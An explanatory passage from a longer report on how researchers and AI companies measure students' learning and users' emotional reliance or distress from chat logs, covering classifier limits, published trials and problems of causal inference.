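| Collaborative output creation | Getting criticism of one's own draft | Polishing an essay that the assistant wrote |

Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell from the text alone whether students who asked for answers to multiple-choice questions were taking an exam at home or a practice test, according to The Hechinger Report. In the blog post *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025), an economics lecturer considers direct output creation the style most likely to involve cheating and collaborative problem solving the least likely. The lecturer also quotes Anthropic's warning that a student who asks Claude to solve homework "with explanations" may exchange several messages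 with Claude and still leave it most of the thinking.

Anthropic also labelled conversations using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts up to creating something new. Claude was mostly creating (39.8%) or analysing (30.2%), and much less often explaining (10.0%) or recalling facts (1.8%). These figures describe Claude's part of the work, not what the students did before or after, or how much they already knew. Fan points out that an expert who can evaluate what they asked for and a novice who can't would get the same label.

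The 47% also doesn't apply to students in general, because computer science students made up 38.6% of the users in the study, compared with 5.4% of US students.

Other classifiers have similar limits. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) sorted 11,406 students' sessions with an AI tutor, from 200 classes at ten institutions, into four types of engagement. In a later education report, Anthropic looked for behaviours it takes as signs of "AI fluency", or skill in using AI, but a student could become very good at using Claude for statistics without getting any better at statistics.

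### Possible signs of learning

Some classifiers detect signs of learning within a conversation. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a set that OpenAI is developing. They identify "learning moments" and label features such as engagement and error correction. Other graders assess whether the learner achieved their objective and track changes in traits such as persistence in the same learner over time.

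A student's own attempt is a promising sign because it shows some of what they can do before the assistant helps. If Karin had written "I got 9/25, is that right?", a reader could see that she had forgotten to account for the ball she kept. But many students make their attempts on paper, so the log doesn't include them, and some students paste in a classmate's work.

An explanation in the student's own words is better evidence of understanding than "got it", but it can still be a paraphrase of what the assistant just wrote. Even a student who understands the explanation at the time may not remember it a week later.

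Follow-up questions may show curiosity, but they may also mean that the explanation was poor or that the student is asking for the next answer. In an experiment described below, programmers who kept asking an assistant to fix or check their code asked more questions than those who delegated the work, and had the lowest test scores of any group.

Needing fewer hints over time would be stronger evidence of learning, if the problems stayed equally hard. Dedicated tutoring programs can check this because they record each step of a solution and the skill each problem requires. In an ordinary chat log, a student who stops asking for hints may have learned the method, moved on to an easier topic, switched to another assistant or given up.

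The classifier also has to recognise these signs correctly. Fan used the leading verb in each work task's description, such as "analyse" or "create", to classify the thinking the task requires. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (kappa 0.80), but the verb method agreed only moderately with human readers (0.49). A classifier that reads the whole conversation should do better, but researchers would have to check its labels before relying on them.

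### Testing students without the assistant

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) compared two maths tutors built on GPT-4 in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

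Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial, which took place at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of the tutors or to a control group with only books and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. For each tutor, the table shows the control group's average score out of 100 plus the tutor's estimated effect.

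| Group | Practice, with any help provided | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The loss was 5.4 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no detectable difference to exam scores. A company that judged the tutors by whether students solved the practice problems would have rated both as better than no AI.

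Asking the students would not have corrected this impression. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't.

The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it this question, its answer was right only 51% of the time. But the harm to students' exam scores was not clearly larger on problems where GPT Base often made errors of logic, so the researchers think the main cause was students relying on it instead of working through the problems. Current models would make far fewer mistakes, but students could still ask them for the answer.

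Other trials have had different results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. They then tested the students without AI, immediately and a week later. In the March version of the paper, they report that access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations and that the gain remained a week later. An earlier laboratory experiment with 117 students in China, described by The Hechinger Report, found that students with ChatGPT improved their essays more than those with a human writing coach, a checklist or no help, but did not learn more about the topic.

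OpenAI ran a trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which uses guided practice and checks of understanding, with more than 300 college students. Those offered study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than those who used Google Search and YouTube without AI summaries. In neuroscience the difference was not distinguishable from zero, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. OpenAI compared everyone offered study mode with the control group, however much they used it, so the result isn't limited to the keenest users. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether study mode's teaching style raised the microeconomics scores or whether any version of ChatGPT would have done so.

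A trial with 165 secondary-school students in the UK tested LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that students tutored by LearnLM were better at applying their knowledge to new problems than those tutored by people alone. Human tutors supervised every LearnLM conversation, so the result may not hold for students who use it unsupervised.

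*AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a tool redesigned for learning with a plain assistant. The tool's users gained more, by 0.56 standard deviations, though the uncertainty was large (0.10 to 1.05). Their advantage over users of a language model set up as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Both figures are for learning measured immediately.

### Whether patterns of use predict test results

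If unaided test scores depend on how people use an assistant, a classifier that recognised those patterns of use might estimate learning from logs alone. The most detailed evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which studied programmers learning a new library (a collection of ready-made code).

In one study, 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not the Trio library had 35 minutes to build two features. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the rest did not. All of them then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished building the features about two minutes sooner, which could be due to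 chance.

The researchers watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Pattern | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to the assistant | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
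| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The differences are large, but the groups are tiny, and the highest average comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more interested in the library. Shen and Tamkin do not claim that the patterns caused the scores.

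A log classifier would also have less information than the researchers, who had screen recordings. The people who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, and most of that work wouldn't appear in a chat log. The two people in the highest-scoring group seemed to work almost the same way as those who left all the coding to the assistant, except that they asked questions at the end. If they had looked up the answers in the library's manual instead, a classifier would probably have put them in the wrong group.

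Fan reviews larger trials with similar patterns. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the students who gained most used AI to explain concepts, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Across trials with a total of 1,222 adults, AI reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But these people also chose how to use the AI, so asking for solutions may not have caused their larger drop.

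Trials that assign the type of assistant avoid this problem. Bastani and colleagues showed that a tutor's design can change exam results. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in giving hints and in having the correct solutions, so the trial did not isolate the effect of hints. It also did not assign students to think for themselves. Fan found three studies that randomly assigned the type of help, but none that assigned how much of the thinking people did.

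*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer by randomly varying the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. Participants asked for more help when it was cheap. Between the first and last phases, their average reward rate rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. One would expect this order if relying on help reduced learning. But the evidence is weak, because even in a one-sided test for harm, a difference as large as the one between cheap help and no AI would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

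The same pattern can also mean different things for different people. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for signs of AI use in the practice records of competitive programmers. Stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who had appeared on the rosters of two major contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Yao interprets this to mean that contests held without AI select people who use it to add to their practice rather than avoid it.

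Patterns of use therefore seem to contain some information about learning. The trials that changed the type of help, or how easily students could get it, make it unlikely that these patterns reflect only which students choose them. A company could use the patterns to find versions of its assistant worth testing properly, but a teacher could not reliably use them to judge whether a particular student has learned.

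### Connecting logs to tests

The most direct way to validate a learning classifier is to compare its labels with the same students' later test scores. Fan tried this with StudyChat, a public dataset of conversations between 181 university students and an assistant, along with the students' grades. Students did much better on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But the exams differed in format, timing and stakes, and the sample was too small to compare different ways of using the assistant.

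Classifier errors shrink the measured difference between groups, so studies need more students to detect it. Suppose half of all students mainly ask for answers, and they score 10 points lower on average than the rest. If the classifier mislabels 20% of each group, the measured gap shrinks to 6 points. Fan suggests planning for differences of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two equal groups, researchers would need about 3,100 students, and more if they recruited whole classes.

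Some learning platforms already have both practice records and exams. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and McGraw Hill used data from ALEKS, a maths platform, to compare students' work on word problems and graphing problems before and after ChatGPT's release. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot, but graphing problems are much harder to enter. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that by late 2025, high-school students were spending 31% less time on word problems and about as much time as before on graphing problems.

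Students got more word problems right than before in unsupervised practice, but their success rate on them in supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to 60%. Performance on graphing problems did not decline, whereas a general fall in mathematical ability would probably have affected both. The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see whether students were using AI, but the pattern is hard to explain without it. The practice records alone would have been misleading, since they showed students getting faster and more accurate.

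OpenAI is testing its learning classifiers and graders with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia over several months. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that devises a new measure to show its own product works. The design partly answers this objection because it includes tests developed by others and can use exam scores from schools. If OpenAI publishes how well its classifiers predict those scores, outsiders will be able to judge the classifiers. This check matters because a grader that rewards good teaching practice could still give high marks to conversations that teach little.

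### When handing over work helps

Not every task a student hands over should count as lost learning. If Karin's course is about choosing the right statistical method, letting the assistant do the arithmetic may leave her more time to think about the choice. Contractor and Reyes found some support for this. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information, which partly explains why they learned more about the topic. These gains in topic knowledge don't show that the students became better writers.

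Withholding help can also fail. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which AI feedback that told students what to change roughly tripled the odds that they revised their work, compared with feedback that only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often couldn't turn the reflective prompts into changes. Students can revise without learning, but a student who doesn't know what to do next may learn little from struggling alone.

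It is hard to decide which work is routine. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the engineers without AI got better at finding errors in code because they had to fix more of them, so work that looks like a chore may still teach a skill. An engineer who already had that skill might lose little by handing the same work to AI. Anthropic uses this distinction to reconcile the quiz results with its own estimates of large time savings, which mostly concern tasks that people already know how to do.

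A classifier would therefore need to know what the student is trying to learn, but Karin's log contains only a question about coloured balls. An assistant could ask her what her goal is. Researchers could then take students with the same goal, randomly vary which parts of the work the assistant does for them, and test them weeks later on both the skill they wanted to learn and the skill they left to the assistant.

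## Detecting distress and emotional reliance

Measures of tone and satisfaction are unlikely to identify people who depend on an assistant for comfort, because they may thank it often and rate it highly. Companies use separate labels to detect emotional reliance, which means being attached to an assistant or needing it at the expense of one's relationships, well-being or obligations. They also look for distress, which people may express whether or not they rely on the assistant.

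### Four things that can look alike in a log

Heavy use, attachment, functional dependence and distress often go together, but Karin could have any one of them without the other three.

| Condition | How it might occur alone |
|---|---|
| Heavy use | Karin works with the assistant six hours a day while she finishes a set of client reports, then hardly opens it for a month |
| Attachment | She chats with a companion character for ten minutes on Sundays and is fond of it, but would manage perfectly well without it |
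| Functional dependence | She can no longer send a difficult email without having the assistant check it, though this takes two minutes a week and she has no feelings about the assistant |
| Distress | Her father dies, and one night she tells the assistant that she can't stop crying |

None of these is emotional reliance by itself. Karin's Sunday chats would become a concern if she began turning down friends to have them, but the log might not include any mention of the friends.

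Researchers also define reliance differently. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "emotional reliance" as any use of an AI for emotional support, and doesn't treat it as a problem in itself. The paper reserves "overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Rates of reliance from different studies may therefore describe different groups of people.

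### OpenAI's classifiers for emotional cues

EmoClassifiersV1 is a set of 25 questions that Phang and colleagues put to a language model. Five broad questions cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. Of the 20 narrow questions, 12 are about the user's messages, six are about the assistant's, and two are about an exchange between them.

Suppose Karin writes "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends" during a long discussion of client reports. The prompt for the narrow classifier gives this sentence as its example of a user who prefers the chatbot to people. But that classifier runs only after a related broad classifier returns "yes", so it would never run if the broad classifiers missed her remark.

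Many of the cues can also appear in ordinary, healthy use. The prompt for affectionate language includes "Thank you for being here" as an example, and Karin's account of her quarrel with Paul would count as sharing a personal problem. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier on a small set of internal examples. They describe the results as statistics about patterns of conversation rather than precise descriptions of individual exchanges.

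In the 28-day trial, the system ran the narrow classifiers on every message and flagged a whole conversation if any one message triggered them. This inflates the rates for long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of messages, and its errors are independent, then

chance of wrongly flagging a conversation with n messages = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of messages as emotional, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5% in a 10-message conversation and 39% in a 100-message one. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would seem more emotional even if they wrote like everyone else.

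The researchers tried a correction, which asks how often a random sample of K messages from the conversation would include a flagged one. For a conversation with N messages, of which m are flagged,

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b messages from a. If K is 10, one flagged message in 100 gives a score of 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to other people's but left the general pattern intact. It also discounts real cases, since someone who mentions despair once in 100 messages would score 0.1 too.

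In its study of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI instead had the model judge each conversation as a whole. This keeps errors from accumulating message by message, although longer transcripts still contain more text that the model could misread.

### Where the cues were concentrated

That study covered more than 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages joined a group of heavy users and stayed in it. The researchers compared this group with a random sample of voice users. Every classifier flagged the heavy users more often, and some, such as the one for pet names, flagged them more than twice as often.

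Phang and colleagues then looked at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. The typical user triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth of users showed the cues regularly, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore reveal little about the people most likely to be affected.

Over the three-month study, most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. But the researchers began following people only after their use had become heavy, so they would have missed any earlier rise. The figures also can't be applied to people who type, because in a separate comparison most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones.

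### Comparing the cues with what users say

The study's best evidence of criterion validity comes from comparing roughly 400 heavy users' survey answers with their conversations. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. They also more often expressed affection, attributed human qualities to ChatGPT and sought emotional support from it.

This shows that the labels contain information about how people see ChatGPT, but not that they identify emotional reliance, because someone can think of ChatGPT as a friend and have plenty of other friends. The survey question about whether using ChatGPT had changed people's desire to interact with others is more relevant, but the answers are still users' own impressions. The survey also appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones.

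In the 28-day trial, the researchers could compare the classifiers' results with standard questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, and those with more social contact showed fewer. The researchers found no similar pattern for participants' initial scores on emotional dependence or problematic use. The classifiers may therefore be better at finding lonely people than dependent ones, which would be a serious weakness in a measure of reliance.

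### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates based on "taxonomies", its detailed guides to the signs of a condition and how ChatGPT should respond. The emotional reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment that harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
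|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

These small shares represent many people. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. Each of the other two shares would be 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

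OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly affect figures this low, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It published no precision or recall figures with the estimates, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for classification errors. It expects to keep revising the taxonomies, so a later figure of 0.10% might reflect a new definition rather than fewer people in distress.

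More than 170 clinicians helped with the project, but their published ratings don't validate the estimates because the clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the users were ill or attached. The tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also grade the model's replies to difficult conversations. An update raised the emotional-reliance score from 51% to 98%, but this score doesn't measure how well OpenAI can find reliant users.

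### Tests against depression questionnaires

Two studies from 2026 compared people's conversations with their scores on the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), a standard set of questions about depression symptoms over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. The 195 people who scored 10 or more used ChatGPT differently, on average, from the rest.

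| Share of conversations | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Expressing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

These differences were too small to identify individuals. The researchers' best statistical model, which used the kinds of words people wrote, had an AUC of 0.591. This means it had a 59.1% chance of ranking a random person with a high score above a random person with a low one, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the people the model flagged as having at least moderate symptoms, 34% had them, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random. The model missed half of the people with such symptoms. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that companies should not use private histories to screen people for depression.

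*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from Ash, an app in which people talk to an AI about their mental health. The researchers, who work for the company that makes Ash, trained a language model to predict users' depression scores from their first week of conversation. On 422 users the model had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual scores and an AUC of 0.88.

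Ash users often describe their mood and sleep, while most ChatGPT conversations are about other things. The studies also differ in method. Ash's maker trained a large language model on data from thousands of users and compared one week of conversation with a questionnaire completed just before that week. The ChatGPT study used word counts and chat histories that could go back much further than the two weeks the questionnaire covers. A stronger model might infer more from ordinary ChatGPT logs.

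The Ash result also depends on who uses the app. About 80% of the test users scored 10 or more, so a model that flagged everyone would have been right about 80% of the time, compared with 91% for the trained model. If the trained model made errors at the same rates among the people in the ChatGPT study, only about 47% of those it flagged would have moderate symptoms or worse.

The model was especially poor at recognising people who were well. Of 29 users with minimal symptoms, it placed only one in the right category and rated nearly all the others as mildly or moderately depressed. A company that used it to track recovery could miss users who had got better. But some of these errors may come from the questionnaire. When another language model checked the transcripts, it found evidence contradicting the user's questionnaire score in 10% of all cases and a third of those scored as minimal.

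### How language models misread distress

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) suggests some reasons for the errors. It compared language models' ratings of posts with those of readers from the community concerned. The models gave great weight to clinical or dramatic phrases such as "lost all hope". They sometimes ignored frustration, anger and physical symptoms because the instructions didn't list them as signs of distress. They also tended to dismiss distress that the writer described in the past tense. For example, they could rate a post about weeks of anxiety that ended well as showing no distress, though community readers saw mild distress.

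*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) estimated the level of user distress represented in a model's internal activity. These estimates tended to be higher than human readers' labels. A classifier may therefore overestimate distress on average and still miss people who express it in unusual ways.

Moore and colleagues studied 19 people harmed by chatbot use and read every message that their classifier had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent ones (62%). They had already revised the definitions over three rounds and set a strict threshold to reduce false positives. They didn't read all the unflagged messages, so they can't say how many cases the classifier missed, and they point out that people use many euphemisms for suicide. They recommend caution about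 any company's claim that a certain proportion of users is in crisis.

### Reliance on companion apps

People use companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI for the relationship, so signs of reliance should be easier to find in those conversations. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users, after removing those that consisted only of role-play. Three to five people read each transcript and looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm.

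At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. As with ChatGPT, the behaviours were concentrated among a few people, and five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that showed any of them. The readers found harm linked to the AI in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

The 63.2% figure is not a rate of overreliance. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, which included asking a character about its "life as a spy". The most frequent was users sharing details of their private lives. Clearer warning signs were rare. Five users said they had no need to talk to other people, and one returned compulsively.

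The harm figure also needs careful interpretation. The researchers separate reliance from harm to study how the two are related, but their list of harms includes dependency and attachment, which overlap with their list of reliance behaviours. Some of the association between reliance and harm therefore follows from the definitions.

They also tested whether three openly available models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could detect the 14 behaviours. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one setup met the researchers' standard. Every setup missed all cases of the other two, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others. These two are the closest to what people fear about companion apps, but the test included only six examples of them in total, too few for a fair test.

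Even the good scores would probably fall in real use. In each test set, one in five messages showed the behaviour being tested. In the full collection, for example, claims that the AI alone could meet the user's needs made up only about 0.1% of users' messages. The published scores also come from the model and prompt that worked best on each behaviour, which tends to make them too high.

### Friends and months that the log leaves out

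A conversation may not show whether someone uses an assistant instead of human support or alongside it. If Karin talks to an assistant at midnight because her friends are asleep, and Paul does the same because he no longer calls his, their conversations could be identical. Sehgal and colleagues report this limitation in their data on ChatGPT. But some users do mention other support. In one group of conversations that Sharma and colleagues found when rating attachment to Claude, people used Claude as their main way to calm themselves in a crisis, but most also mentioned therapists, friends or partners.

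A longer history can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Among people who had used ChatGPT for at least six months, Sehgal and colleagues found that those with higher depression scores had more months in which mental health came up unusually often. But long histories are hard to get, even from willing donors. In the companion-app study, only 63 participants supplied usable dates, and half of their histories covered about two and a half hours or less.

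OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These tests may show how a model behaves after many messages, but they can't show whether an assistant reduces users' contact with other people, because the users are simulated. To measure that, researchers would have to ask real users about their social lives more than once and compare the answers with their conversation logs.

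### Whether disclosing distress is a bad sign

A fall in the measured rate of distress is not necessarily progress, because the rate depends on both how many users are distressed and how many of them say so. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are suicidal, and 600 of them tell the assistant. If a new version answers so coldly that only 300 do, the measured rate halves even though just as many users are suicidal. A company might report this as an improvement when 300 people have stopped asking for help.

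Moore and colleagues cite evidence that talking about thoughts of suicide or self-harm can benefit patients if the listener handles it well. ChatGPT may also be the only listener available at 3 a.m. In a selected set of conversations, people with depressive symptoms sought support in 11.3% of theirs, compared with 5.3% for others. They may be seeking help sensibly, they may have nobody else, or both.

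In the companion-app study, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Nguyen and colleagues list this among the harms as an example of negative emotions. The suggestion may have hurt her by reminding her of what she lacked, or it may have prompted her to say something she already felt and had told nobody.

A distress label is therefore better evidence of need than of harm. To learn whether the assistant helped, researchers need to know what happened after the conversation. A log can show whether the assistant suggested a doctor or a crisis line, but seldom whether the person called. In the donated ChatGPT histories, such suggestions were about as common for people with high depression scores (16.9%) as for others (16.0%).

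How much a false positive matters depends on what the company does with the label. Errors can partly cancel out or be corrected in a published average, but a single error can affect someone's life if the company acts on it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies should require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and that an automated label alone should never justify a drastic response.

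OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may alert if the user seems at risk of self-harm. A trained person reviews each case before any alert goes out, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, and the contact doesn't receive the conversation. The company concedes that an alert may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through, but the contact can ask the user directly, which neither the classifier nor the reviewer has done.

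## Did the assistant cause the change?

The causal effect of a conversation is the difference between how someone fares after it and how the same person would have fared without it. Take Karin's mood, on a scale from 0 to 10, an hour after she tells the assistant about her quarrel with Paul. If Y(1) is her mood when she has had the conversation and Y(0) is her mood at the same hour when she has not, then

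causal effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Karin either has the conversation or doesn't, so nobody can observe both her mood with it, Y(1), and her mood without it, Y(0). If she has it, Y(0) is the counterfactual, and nobody can recover it from the log, however detailed. Researchers can estimate an average effect by using other people's moods to infer what would have happened without the conversation, but an average of zero could mean that the assistant changed nothing or that it helped half the users and harmed the other half.

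The definition also requires a decision about what "without it" means. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two conversation groups and did not fall in the other two. GPT-3 therefore looked helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. 404 Media describes a study of new college students in which texting with a random person had a significant effect and chatting with a bot did not. Karin's real alternative may have been to call a friend, which neither study tested.

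### Moods that recover without help

A change in mood from before to after a conversation has two parts:

Y(1) − mood before = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − mood before]

The difference between a user's state before and after a conversation is the assistant's causal effect plus the change that would have happened anyway. Sentiment shift mixes the two in the same way, even if users' wording matches their mood perfectly.

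People who seek comfort usually write when they feel worse than normal, and most of them would feel somewhat better an hour later whatever they did. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose Karin's mood is usually 7 and has fallen to 3 when she opens the assistant. If moods an hour apart have a correlation of 0.6 and vary by the same amount, her expected mood an hour later, with no help from anyone, is

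7 + 0.6 × (3 − 7) = 4.6

That is a rise of 1.6 points. The table shows the results three invented assistants would get if each talked to 1,000 people in Karin's position.

| Assistant | Mood before | Mood an hour later | Rise | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.0 | 5.4 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Useless | 3.0 | 4.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Harmful | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

All three would show an improvement, even the one that left people worse off. A larger sample would not correct this, because everyone in it wrote at a low moment. Measurement error adds to the problem, because a very low opening score is often partly due to classifier error, and the same error is unlikely to recur when the closing messages are scored.

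In the 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialised least at the start tended to socialise a little more by the end, while those who socialised most tended to socialise a little less. This was puzzling because participants who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more (a correlation of −0.09 between starting socialising and use), and heavier users tended to have larger declines in socialising (−0.217 between use and the change in socialising). The researchers suggest regression to the mean as an explanation, and they found the same tendency in all four of the trial's main outcomes.

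### Who turns to an assistant, and how

Comparing users with non-users at the same time avoids the problem of passing moods, but the two groups may differ for other reasons:

gap between users and non-users = average effect on users + gap that would exist anyway

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively. Chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. Lonely people may well be more likely to seek out a companion, so these figures don't show that companions do harm. Suppose companion users rate their well-being at 5.0 on average and other people at 6.5, but the users would have averaged 4.7 without their companions. Users would then score 1.5 points lower than other people, even though companions had raised their well-being by 0.3 points.

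People also choose which version of a service to use. On ChatGPT, most of OpenAI's classifiers for emotional cues flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. It would be natural to conclude that speaking aloud draws out people's feelings. But a ratio of that size can arise even if voice has no effect at all. Suppose emotionally inclined users show cues in 20% of their conversations and everyone else in 1%, whether they speak or type. If the first kind of user makes up 5% of those who type and 40% of those who speak, and all users have equally many conversations, the rates are

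text: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

voice: 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 1% = 8.6%

Voice seems to make conversations more than four times as emotional, but researchers have to assign people to use voice or text to find out whether it does.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The trial did this. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, give the full account. The researchers gave participants special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use them for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes:

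- text only
- a voice with a neutral, professional manner
- a voice with a more engaging manner than ChatGPT's default

Each participant was also randomly assigned one of three tasks. Some got a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine conditions, and 981 people finished the study, an average of 109 per condition.

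Random assignment makes groups alike on average at the start, including in ways nobody measured. In OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups and found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues. Their classifiers flagged the assistant's messages more often in text than in either voice mode. Text users also showed more cues than voice users, on average across messages. They infer that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

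That is the most likely explanation for most of the gap on the platform, but the trial doesn't prove it. Two-thirds of the participants were assigned topics, nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and those in the voice groups could still type. Voice might also strongly affect the few people who would choose it for company and barely affect the rest, and a trial that assigns modes to everyone would average the two effects.

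The main outcomes came from questionnaires rather than classifiers.

| Outcome | Scale | First measured | Among people who used ChatGPT longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | At the start | Higher |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | At the start | Lower |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | After a week | Higher |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1 to 5 | After a week | Higher |

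Overall, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised less. The study first measured dependence and problematic use after the first week, which is a weakness because the starting scores would already include any effect the mode or task had during that week.

The comparisons between conditions depend on the analysis. In the March 2025 version of the paper, which adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, and reported less problematic use. People with personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. In the October 2025 version, Fang and colleagues dropped the adjustment and found no significant effect of mode or task on loneliness or socialising. Personal conversations still lowered dependence slightly, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05).

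### Why adjusting for length can mislead

The mode can change how long people talk, so adjusting for time spent may not make comparisons between them fair. The group with the engaging voice and no set topic was the most common among the heaviest tenth of users.

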